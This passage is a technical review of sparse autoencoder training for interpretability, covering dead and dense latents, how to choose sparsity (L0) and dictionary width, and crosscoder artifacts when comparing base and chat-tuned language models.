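1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error of the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use them to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
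4. Add $\alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$ to the training loss, with $\alpha$ typically $1/32$.

This increases the computation required by about 10%. Gao and colleagues also initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and these two measures together produced most of the reduction in dead latents.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE had about eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. Since all three SAEs used the same activations, a large mean activation can't by itself explain the increase in dead latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures,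 compared with 7% with them in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4.

AuxK, however, applies ReLU to the dead latents before using them, so a latent whose pre-activation is always negative gets no gradient from AuxK either. Simon and colleagues found that such latents revive only as the decoder offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, which all latents share, slowly moves toward the mean activation. In synthetic data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. Latents that merely missed the top $k$ revived much sooner, because the live latents above them shrank during training. AuxK did help keep some of these latents' pre-activations from falling below zero while the ranking changed.

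Starting $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the center of the activations avoids the wait. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023, but later work did so inconsistently. In the experiments of Simon and colleagues, centering cut the share of dead features at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, a protein model. Centering alone failed on Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance, so the researchers also had to rescale the directions to equal variance.

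Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on the two older methods:

- *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), on medical document search, added AuxK to an SAE with 9,216 latents and $k = 64$. The average number of dead latents fell from 2,713 to 38, although the result varied widely over three runs.
- *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) also used AuxK with 512 dead latents at a time. Sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their latents, and some never finished.
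- *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used resampling on a layer of SmolLM3-3B, an open language model. Training became unstable unless the procedure also reset the thresholds of the resampled latents.

### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

A dictionary can have no dead latents by the usual count and still contain thousands of latents that do nothing useful. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents with firing frequencies around $10^{-7}$, which they considered an artifact of SAE training with no counterpart in the language model.

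Neel Nanda found a larger cluster of rarely firing latents in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on another one-layer language model. None of the latents was dead, but about 60% had a firing frequency below $10^{-4}$. In the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, by Nanda's account, 4% were dead and 7% were in the ultra-low cluster. Nanda couldn't interpret the rare latents, and removing them made little difference. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the layer's activations, it preserved 92% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions with these latents and 91% without them.

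The encoder weights of the rarely firing features in Nanda's SAE pointed in nearly the same direction. For 97.5% of these features, the cosine similarity with the cluster's average was above 0.95, and on one input 95% of them were active together. But their decoder directions had little in common. A second SAE with a different seed had a cluster with almost the same encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96), which made Nanda suspect that the direction reflected a real property of the model. But when Nanda forced a new SAE to avoid that direction, another cluster formed around a different one.

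A commenter on the post proposed that these latents are still dying. When a useless latent fires, the L1 penalty adjusts its encoder so that it fires less often. A latent fires least when its encoder direction leaves nearly all the data on one side of a boundary, so all the dying latents would converge on the direction that does this best. No similar pressure aligns their decoder directions. The proposal would explain why the same encoder direction returns with a new seed and why a different one replaces it when it is unavailable. It also fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that longer training kills more of the rare latents.

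This account predicts that dying latents will fire less and less often, but late in training the firing frequency of Nanda's latents rose from below $10^{-5}$ to between $10^{-4.5}$ and $10^{-4}$. That is hundreds of times the frequency of the Anthropic cluster, so the two clusters may have different causes. Nanda's training also reinitialized the least frequently firing latents at regular intervals and, because of a bug, let the lengths of the decoder directions drift. Either could have affected the result.

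More recent SAEs have a similar problem. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with known features, reports many dead latents at an L0 of 15 despite an auxiliary loss. These latents did fire, but far too rarely to count as alive during training. The paper suggests that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima, arrangements that small changes can't improve.

### Spurious minima

Tang and colleagues prove that many poor arrangements of this general kind exist. Their theorem covers cases with at least as many latents as features, where each feature is assigned to exactly one latent and at least one latent has two or more features. If some encoder can produce such an assignment, there is a partial minimum with the same assignment and a loss above zero. At a partial minimum, changing only the decoder can't lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder without altering the assignment.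 Their example of two latents, one that responds to two features and one that is dead, is a special case of this theorem.

If a dictionary has at least as many latents as there are features, and one latent represents two features, some other latent must represent none. A latent that blends two features can therefore occur alongside a dead latent elsewhere in the dictionary.

The theorem doesn't establish how often training gets stuck this way. At a partial minimum, changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the loss, so training need not get stuck there. The theorem also concerns a simplified loss that treats features as if they occurred one at a time. Tang and colleagues justify this simplification for $n$ features if each is present in at most $1/n$ of inputs. Their benchmark has 1,000 features, each present in about 1% of inputs, ten times that limit.

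One proposed remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that pulls some latents toward feature directions that researchers already know. The benchmark results give the share of the remaining features that had a latent with a similarity above 0.95. Anchoring raised this share from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK SAEs and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK SAEs. For ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, it was 0% with and without anchoring.

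The gain looked larger on image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, where the average embedding of each image class stood in for a true feature. There the share rose from 0% to about 24% with 30 anchors. But one latent can match several classes with similar averages, so fewer than 24% of the classes may have gotten their own latents. Tang and colleagues tested resampling dead latents on Llama 3.1 8B, and it lowered the final loss.

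### Whether revived latents recover features

A lower loss is weak evidence that revived latents match features. Both revival methods direct latents toward whatever the dictionary reconstructs badly, which can include noise. It can also be right for latents to die when a dictionary has more latents than the data have features. In the *Broken Latents* experiment, the surplus latents that survived were a duplicate and a composite.

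Bricken and colleagues reported that resampling increased the number of latents around the higher-frequency peak, where almost all latents seemed interpretable. This is better evidence than the loss, but it is still indirect.

The most direct comparison comes from Simon and colleagues, who prevented death by centering. On synthetic data, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its best match rose from 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent detected with an F1 score above 0.7:

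| Dictionary width | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary detected more concepts than the largest uncentered one, so some of the dead latents had reduced the number of concepts the uncentered dictionaries could detect. But doubling the centered dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents added only six concepts. The extra latents may represent properties outside the list, or may be fragments and duplicates.

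The same experiments also show that the dead share can be a misleading measure of quality. Rescaling each activation to a standard size reduced the dead share on ESM3 from about 75% to about 20%, yet the SAE detected fewer concepts. None of these comparisons tested what individual latents represented after revival, so the case for keeping latents alive is strongest where centering prevents them from dying.

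### Latents that fire too often

Some latents are active on 10–50% of tokens. These dense latents look like artifacts, because a sparse method should not need them and the text that activates them often has no obvious theme. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a penalty to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that removing them would often discard real information.

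In their first experiment, on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they trained an SAE, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Dense latents therefore come from something in the activations, but the network may still make little use of it, as with the high-variance direction that Braun and colleagues studied.

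There is evidence that the model uses some dense latents. One group lies along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one of these directions changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly it spreads its probabilities) much more than removing a random latent's direction did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the scaling in the final normalization step, so the model seems to adjust its confidence through that step. A second group, with 21 latents or about a fifth of the dense latents at layer 25, raises or lowers the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. Others track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to almost every prediction.

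A stranger group of latents in the middle layers seems to change meaning from one text to the next. In one text, one latent in a pair was active on passages about healthcare and the other on passages about press conferences. In another text, the same two latents separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. Steering toward one of the two often moved the model's continuation toward the matching topic. A language model compared these continuations with passages that activated each latent. It found 4% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. A fixed description of such a latent would be wrong even if the latent is real.

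Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the meaningful dense latents may point in the wrong directions. Dense latents are often active together, so sparsity does little to prevent the rotation that Zhao describes, and the latents can span the right subspace as a group even though no single latent matches a feature.

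### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with almost exactly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Sun and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder weights by that of their decoder directions. The product is close to 1 for both opposite pairs and exact duplicates, so they checked the signs of the similarities and found that all the high scores came from opposite pairs.

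Dorrell derives this pattern from the training objective for activations that vary along a single line. The position along the line is a variable that counts as active whenever it is above its minimum. If the penalty is small, the best dictionary has one latent when the variable is active less than half the time, and two opposite latents when it is active more often.

The decoder offset affects how many latents a feature needs. When reconstruction is nearly exact, the L1 sum is the total distance of the data from the offset, which is smallest when the offset is at the median. For the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median is 0 and the other values lie above it, so one latent is enough. For the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an offset of 0 would also need only one latent, but the L1 sum would be 10. Moving the offset to the median, 2, lowers the sum to 6, but the dictionary then needs two latents,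 one for the values below the offset and one for those above it.

Each latent in the second example is active on two of the five values. At most half the data can lie on either side of a median, which fits the observation that dense latents are rarely active on more than half of all tokens. Dorrell also cites experiments in which the pairs disappeared when the activation function allowed negative values.

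Setting one latent of such a pair to zero removes only half of the variable's range. In their entropy experiment, Sun and colleagues instead removed the whole direction from the activations, so they needed to test only one latent per pair. The latents for healthcare and press conferences were also an opposite pair, with one topic for each sign of the direction, so a description of either latent alone would miss half of what the direction represents.

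## How to set the sparsity level

The activation frequencies of all the latents in a dictionary add up to its L0. Researchers set L0 before training, either directly, as the $k$ in BatchTopK, or indirectly, through the weight of a sparsity penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the data determine the right L0, and that setting it too low corrupts nearly every latent. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice, assuming that lowering it reduces accuracy somewhat but that any reasonably low value is valid.

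### A toy model with five features

Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of features present per input) is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovers all five features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained an SAE with an L0 of 1.8. A fractional value is possible because BatchTopK counts active latents across a whole batch. They initialized the SAE at the correct solution, so that any change would come from the training objective rather than a poor initialization. Training moved it away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another. When they changed the correlations to −0.4, the component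 of feature 0 in these latents was negative instead.

The mixing grew as the correlation strengthened and as L0 fell further below 2, and it disappeared when the correlation was zero. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features. The pattern was the same when the feature directions overlapped slightly, but the SAE was more fragile, so the researchers had to test it at an L0 of 1.9 instead of 1.8.

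Negative components may be the larger problem in language models, because most topics in text rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with a mixed latent changes many features at once, possibly in combinations that never occurred in training. They suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they did not test it.

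### Too low and too high an L0

The larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most frequent feature is present in about a third of inputs and the rarest in about one in twenty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained three SAEs, with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly.

At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. When L0 is too high, a correct dictionary can already reconstruct the activations, and the extra active latents allow other codes that are just as accurate. The training objective then doesn't push strongly toward or away from the correct directions. When L0 is too low, the objective favors wrong directions.

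When L0 is low, an SAE with wrong directions can reconstruct its inputs better than one with the correct directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88. A trained SAE with the same L0 and wrong directions had an error of 2.73, which is 44% lower, so better optimization would not have led to the correct dictionary.

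### Why the squared error rewards mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this. Both assume perpendicular features, one latent per feature, an encoder that uses the same weights as the decoder, and no offsets.

The first theorem covers two features and an SAE that can activate only one latent per input. If the features sometimes occur together, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes them. In the paper's example, feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both features occur in another 40%, and the rest are empty. With correct latents, the expected error is 0.4, because the reconstruction misses one feature whenever both are present. Changing the first latent to a mix of features 1 and 2, in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, lowers the expected error to 0.154. The example keeps the second latent fixed at feature 2, which never occurs alone. If the second latent could change too,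 one latent for feature 1 and a composite latent for the pair would give an error of zero. In this case, the L0 limit favors the same composites as the L1 penalty.

The second theorem extends the result to any number of features under TopK. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ is not among the $k$ largest. Then the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, because tilting latent $i$ slightly toward feature $j$ lowers the expected error. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of the tilt, $A$ stands for inputs of this kind, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features, the error changes at the rate

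$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0.$$

If both features have strength 1 and only latent $i$ is active, the correct latent leaves an error of 1, and a tilt of 0.1 reduces this to about 0.80. On inputs where the tilt increases the error, it adds at most 0.02. Halving the tilt roughly halves the reduction but cuts the increase to a quarter, so a small enough tilt lowers the average error however rare the inputs it helps are.

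The theorem does not fully match the experiments. It applies to every pair of features that sometimes occur together, whatever their correlation. It always predicts a positive component, but the five-feature SAE showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative components at negative correlation. The paper attributes the negative sign to the correlation, yet the formula contains the product of two positive strengths, which can't be negative.

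The difference is probably due to the decoder offset, which the trained SAEs have and the theorem leaves out. Suppose a feature of strength 1 has no latent of its own and is present in 60% of the inputs where latent $i$ is active and 30% of the inputs where it is not. An offset of 0.3 is the best constant estimate for the inactive inputs, so latent $i$ lowers the error most by adding another 0.3 when it is active. If the two rates were equal, it should add nothing, and if the feature were rarer when latent $i$ is active, it should subtract some of the feature. With an offset, the mixing therefore follows the correlation, as in the experiments.

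The second theorem also gives reason to doubt TopK, even with $k$ set to the true L0. Its condition holds whenever some inputs contain more than $k$ features, which can still happen at that setting because the true L0 is an average. If the five toy features were independent, 32% of inputs would contain more than two of them. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ would have to leave features out on all those inputs, but a BatchTopK SAE would not have to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to carry over to TopK but did not test TopK separately.

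### Why sparsity-reconstruction plots can mislead

Papers that introduce a new SAE design usually plot explained variance against L0, and readers take the design with the higher curve to be better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew such a plot for the fifty-feature data, comparing trained SAEs with the hand-built SAE that has the true directions. At every L0 below 11, the trained SAEs explained more variance than the hand-built one. At an L0 of 1 or 2, they explained more than twice as much, although their latents hardly resembled the features. A training method that always returned the true features would therefore look worse than ordinary training on this plot at any L0 below 11.

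In this toy model, the correct dictionary reconstructs the activations once L0 is high enough, so the plot is arguably unfair to it only at settings where no dictionary can work properly. But researchers don't know the true L0 of a language model, so they can't tell which part of the plot to trust.

Ranking SAE designs by reconstruction can also be misleading over a range that includes the true L0. *SynthSAEBench*, whose data have overlapping features and a true L0 of 34, compared five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, explained the most variance but matched the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, had the best latents but explained variance poorly.

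### Measuring the similarity of decoder directions

Without known features, researchers need a sign of mixing that they can compute from the SAE itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the mean pairwise decoder similarity, which is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. For a dictionary with $h$ latents,

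$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

As an example, take three latents in four dimensions. If each matches a different perpendicular feature, all three similarities are 0, and so is $c_{\text{dec}}$. Now suppose that each latent also contains some of a fourth feature, positively in the first two and negatively in the third:

$$d_1 = (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), \quad d_2 = (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6), \quad d_3 = (0, 0, 0.8, -0.6).$$

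The cosine similarities are 0.36 between $d_1$ and $d_2$, −0.36 between $d_1$ and $d_3$, and −0.36 between $d_2$ and $d_3$. The average of their absolute values is 0.36. The signed average is −0.12, because positive and negative mixing partly cancel.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the general version of this example. If the true features are perpendicular and at least two latents mix in the same extra feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is higher than for the correct dictionary. In a real network, the features overlap, so the lowest possible value isn't zero. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. $c_{\text{dec}}$ is therefore useful mainly for comparing SAEs of the same width on the same layer.

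The measure also can't be used to test for duplicates. A dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so a thousand exact duplicates would raise the average by only about 0.000002. Mixing is easier to detect because it affects many pairs at once.

To use the measure, researchers train SAEs at several values of L0 and compare their $c_{\text{dec}}$. On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the researchers represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap. An earlier version of the paper used a different measure, based on how strongly the decoder directions project onto ordinary inputs. That measure was also lowest at 11 but nearly flat just above it.

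The best L0 also depends on the dictionary width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most frequent features present at once. The narrow dictionary still blended in some of the other features. *SynthSAEBench* reports a similar result for SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on data with 16,384 features. An L0 of 25 suited most SAE designs better than the true value of 34, though none recovered the features fully at any setting.

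### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens per SAE and three seeds per L0. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can do a task using only a few latents.

On Llama, the curve of $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was high at low L0, then fell sharply and stayed almost flat over a long range of higher values, with the minimum somewhere in that range. The elbow, the lowest L0 reached before $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply as L0 decreases, was more useful than the minimum on both curves. It was at about 200 for both models, where probing performance also peaked.

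The researchers also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each SAE on a billion tokens. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Probing performance was again best near the elbow. But at high L0, JumpReLU kept a lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ than BatchTopK and did much better at probing.

The likely reason is that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. To examine this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected ordinary inputs onto the decoder directions of the BatchTopK SAEs. Most latents should be irrelevant to any given input, so most projections should be close to zero. The projections were widely spread at an L0 of 10 or 2,000, a sign of heavy mixing, and much closer to zero at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero, but a separate group of large projections had appeared.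 Some latents had apparently become purer while others had become more mixed. JumpReLU can adapt better because each latent has its own threshold, while a trained BatchTopK SAE uses one threshold for all latents.

In the toy model, JumpReLU's L0 also stayed close to the true value over a wide range of penalty weights, so the exact weight mattered less.

Agreement with probing is the main evidence that $c_{\text{dec}}$ works on real networks, but this evidence is limited. On layer 12, probing F1 scores varied by only a few hundredths across the whole range of L0. Probing is also a weak test of whether latents match features, because random dictionaries can do as well as trained ones, according to work cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves consider $c_{\text{dec}}$ better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too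 low, than at finding the exact optimum.

Most public SAEs with a recorded L0 on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAEs, have a value below 100. If the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 or more, many SAEs for models of this size or larger are too sparse. The earlier finding that absorption becomes more common as SAEs get sparser also suggests that many have too low an L0.

### A procedure for choosing L0

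Training a separate SAE for every candidate L0 takes a lot of compute, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 within one training run. Their method changes L0 slightly, checks 100 steps later whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ has risen or fallen, and adjusts L0 accordingly. A small downward bias keeps L0 moving where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is flat. The method worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

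The attempt also showed that if L0 drops too low, even temporarily, the SAE can settle into a poor local minimum and stay there after L0 rises again. Training should therefore start with too many active latents and approach the target from above.

These results support the following procedure:

1. Fix the layer, the training data and the dictionary width. Choose BatchTopK or JumpReLU.
2. Train SAEs at widely spaced values of L0, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with at least two seeds each. If L0 changes during a run, start high and lower it.
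3. Compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each SAE and plot it against L0.
4. Find the elbow, where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to rise sharply as L0 falls. Train a few more SAEs around it.
5. If the curve is flat above the elbow, stay near its lower end, but on the flat side. An L0 that is slightly too high usually does less damage than one that is too low.
6. If labeled data are available, check the choice with sparse probing. If the two measures disagree, trust $c_{\text{dec}}$ only to exclude values on the steep part of the curve.
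7. Repeat the search if the width, the layer or the kind of data changes.

A comprehensive search would vary width and sparsity together, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did in 2022 using the L1 penalty. The dictionary's purpose can also affect the choice within the flat range. In *SynthSAEBench*, a higher L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but activate more often when the features were absent. A researcher who wants to detect every instance of a rare behavior might choose a higher L0 than a researcher who wants few false alarms.

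### How an L1 penalty creates false differences between models

Two dictionaries with the same L0 can have different faults if they were made sparse by different methods. An L1 penalty, for example, shrinks the activations it doesn't set to zero. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured a reduction of about 25% in SAEs with an L0 of about 22. In an ordinary SAE, this shrinkage mostly affects accuracy, but it can lead to false conclusions when researchers use a dictionary to compare two models.

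To compare two models, researchers use a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs both models' activations from one shared code. Each latent has one activation per input but two decoder directions, one for each model. A typical comparison is between a base model and a chat model made from it by further training (fine-tuning). If a latent's decoder direction for the base model has a length near zero, the latent contributes only to the chat model's reconstruction. In earlier work, researchers interpreted these chat-only latents as concepts that the model had learned during fine-tuning.

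Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which an L1 penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only. In a crosscoder, the penalty for each latent is its activation times the summed lengths of its two decoder directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2 \right).$$

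They call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and its latent has an activation of 1 whenever the concept is present. With a squared-error loss and $\lambda = 0.4$, the best length for each decoder direction is the concept's strength in that model minus 0.2, or zero if the result is negative. The chat direction has length 0.8 and the base direction has length 0, so the dictionary represents the concept as chat-only although it is present in both models.

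The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared latent with an activation of 1 and two decoder directions of length 1 adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. The crosscoder can replace it with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same inputs. Each adds $\lambda$, and the reconstruction doesn't change, so the L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK does, because the shared latent counts as one active latent and the pair counts as two. BatchTopK also doesn't directly penalize the length of a decoder direction, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage.

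### Testing whether a latent is exclusive to one model

Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling, which checks whether a supposedly chat-only latent helps explain the base model's activations. It works as follows:

1. Take the latent's activations and its chat direction.
2. Find the factor $\beta^{\text{base}}$ by which to multiply them so that they come as close as possible to the base model's activations.
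3. Find the factor $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ for the chat model in the same way.
4. Compute the ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$.

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. For example, the concept might be present in the chat model every time the latent is active, but in the base model only 70% of those times. If its strength is always the same when present, the ratio is 0.7. A latent that is specific to the chat model can still have a ratio slightly above 0, because its direction overlaps with those of other features.

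Minder and colleagues repeated the test on two parts of the base model's activations to find out which problem caused a high ratio. If the concept appears in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is complete shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents must have supplied it, so the cause is decoupling.

The comparison used two crosscoders, one trained with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, so the difference in results did not come from the sparsity level. The comparison was then repeated on other pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents that looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model, judging by the lengths of their directions, and how many of those were false, meaning that their ratio was above 0.6.

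| Fine-tuned model | False latents with L1 | False latents with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (49.5%) | 13 of 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58.1%) | 2 of 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 235 of 246 (95.5%) | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 (98.3%) | 0 of 0 |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK had no false latents because it had no exclusive latents at all, so these rows are weaker evidence for it than the others. A fairer comparison takes equal numbers of latents from both crosscoders, starting with those whose directions differ most in length. Among the top 3,176 from each for the Gemma chat model, 301 BatchTopK latents but only 13 L1 latents passed a strict version of the test, which requires both the shrinkage and the decoupling ratio to be below 0.2.

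The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs were active on the same inputs, as decoupling predicts. But about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, so they may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept. As with duplicates and fragments, similar directions alone aren't enough to identify decoupling.

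An intervention by Minder and colleagues supports the test. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Adding all latents reduced this gap by 78% over the first nine tokens they measured, for both crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as the other crosscoder, but its decoder lengths did not show which latents captured it.

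With BatchTopK, the half of the selected latents that looked most exclusive reduced the gap by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With L1, the half that looked most exclusive did no better than the other half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as with BatchTopK. Researchers who already have an L1 crosscoder can therefore use latent scaling to find its useful latents without retraining.

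Over full responses, however, the crosscoders' reconstruction error reduced the gap slightly more than the latents did, so both dictionaries miss much of the chat model's behavior. Their L0 of 100 is also only half the value Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for SAEs on the neighboring layer of the base model. The best value for a crosscoder may be different, but some latents correctly labeled as chat-only could still blend several features.

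### What BatchTopK misses

BatchTopK makes false differences rarer partly because it favors shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, and an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK selects the shared latent, even though the exclusive one lowers its own model's error more. Selecting the active latents separately for each model produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling.

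*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. A latent in one model's reserved part can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction. On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was narrow. But it usually had more false positives, which were either reserved latents that matched a shared concept or latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

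The misses also matter in practice. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several designs on ten models fine-tuned to change their behavior in a narrow, known way. A design succeeded on a model if it found a latent that matched the change and could steer it. A BatchTopK crosscoder with $k = 200$ succeeded on five of the ten, and one with $k = 400$ on four. The paper's own design, which reserves latents for differences between the models' activations, succeeded on all ten.

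## How to choose the number of features

The best L0 depends on the dictionary width, which researchers also have to choose before training. Shi and colleagues note that researchers set this width without knowing how many features the network has. The search for the right width began in 2022, when Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for signs of it in data with known features.

### Recovering a known number of features

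The experiment used 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features. Each data point was a weighted sum of about five of them, with weights between 0 and 1. Some features appeared more often than others, and some tended to occur together.

To score a dictionary, they used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). It takes each true feature $f_g$, finds the latent whose decoder direction aligns with it best, and averages these best similarities over all $G$ features:

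$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(d_j, f_g).$$

For example, let the true features be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let the dictionary have three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The best similarities are 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9. The duplicate latent doesn't lower the score. A high MMCS therefore means that most features have a matching latent, even though the dictionary may also contain many latents that match no feature. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

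With 512 latents, L1 weights from about 0.03 to 0.3 recovered the features. Width mattered less, since dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features still recovered almost all of the features, although the MMCS slowly declined as width increased.

Wider dictionaries needed larger L1 weights, partly because this loss averages the L1 term over all latents instead of summing it. If the width doubles and the same number of latents stay active, the average halves, so the weight must double to keep the penalty the same.

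### Three signs of the right width

With a real network, researchers can't compute the MMCS against the true features. Sharkey and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes.

The first step was to count dead latents, defined here as latents silent on 128,000 consecutive data points. Almost none died when the dictionary had 512 latents or fewer. Dead latents appeared when the dictionary was wider or the penalty was too strong. The widest dictionary without dead latents had 512 latents, and its strongest usable penalty weight was 0.177, which was well within the good range.

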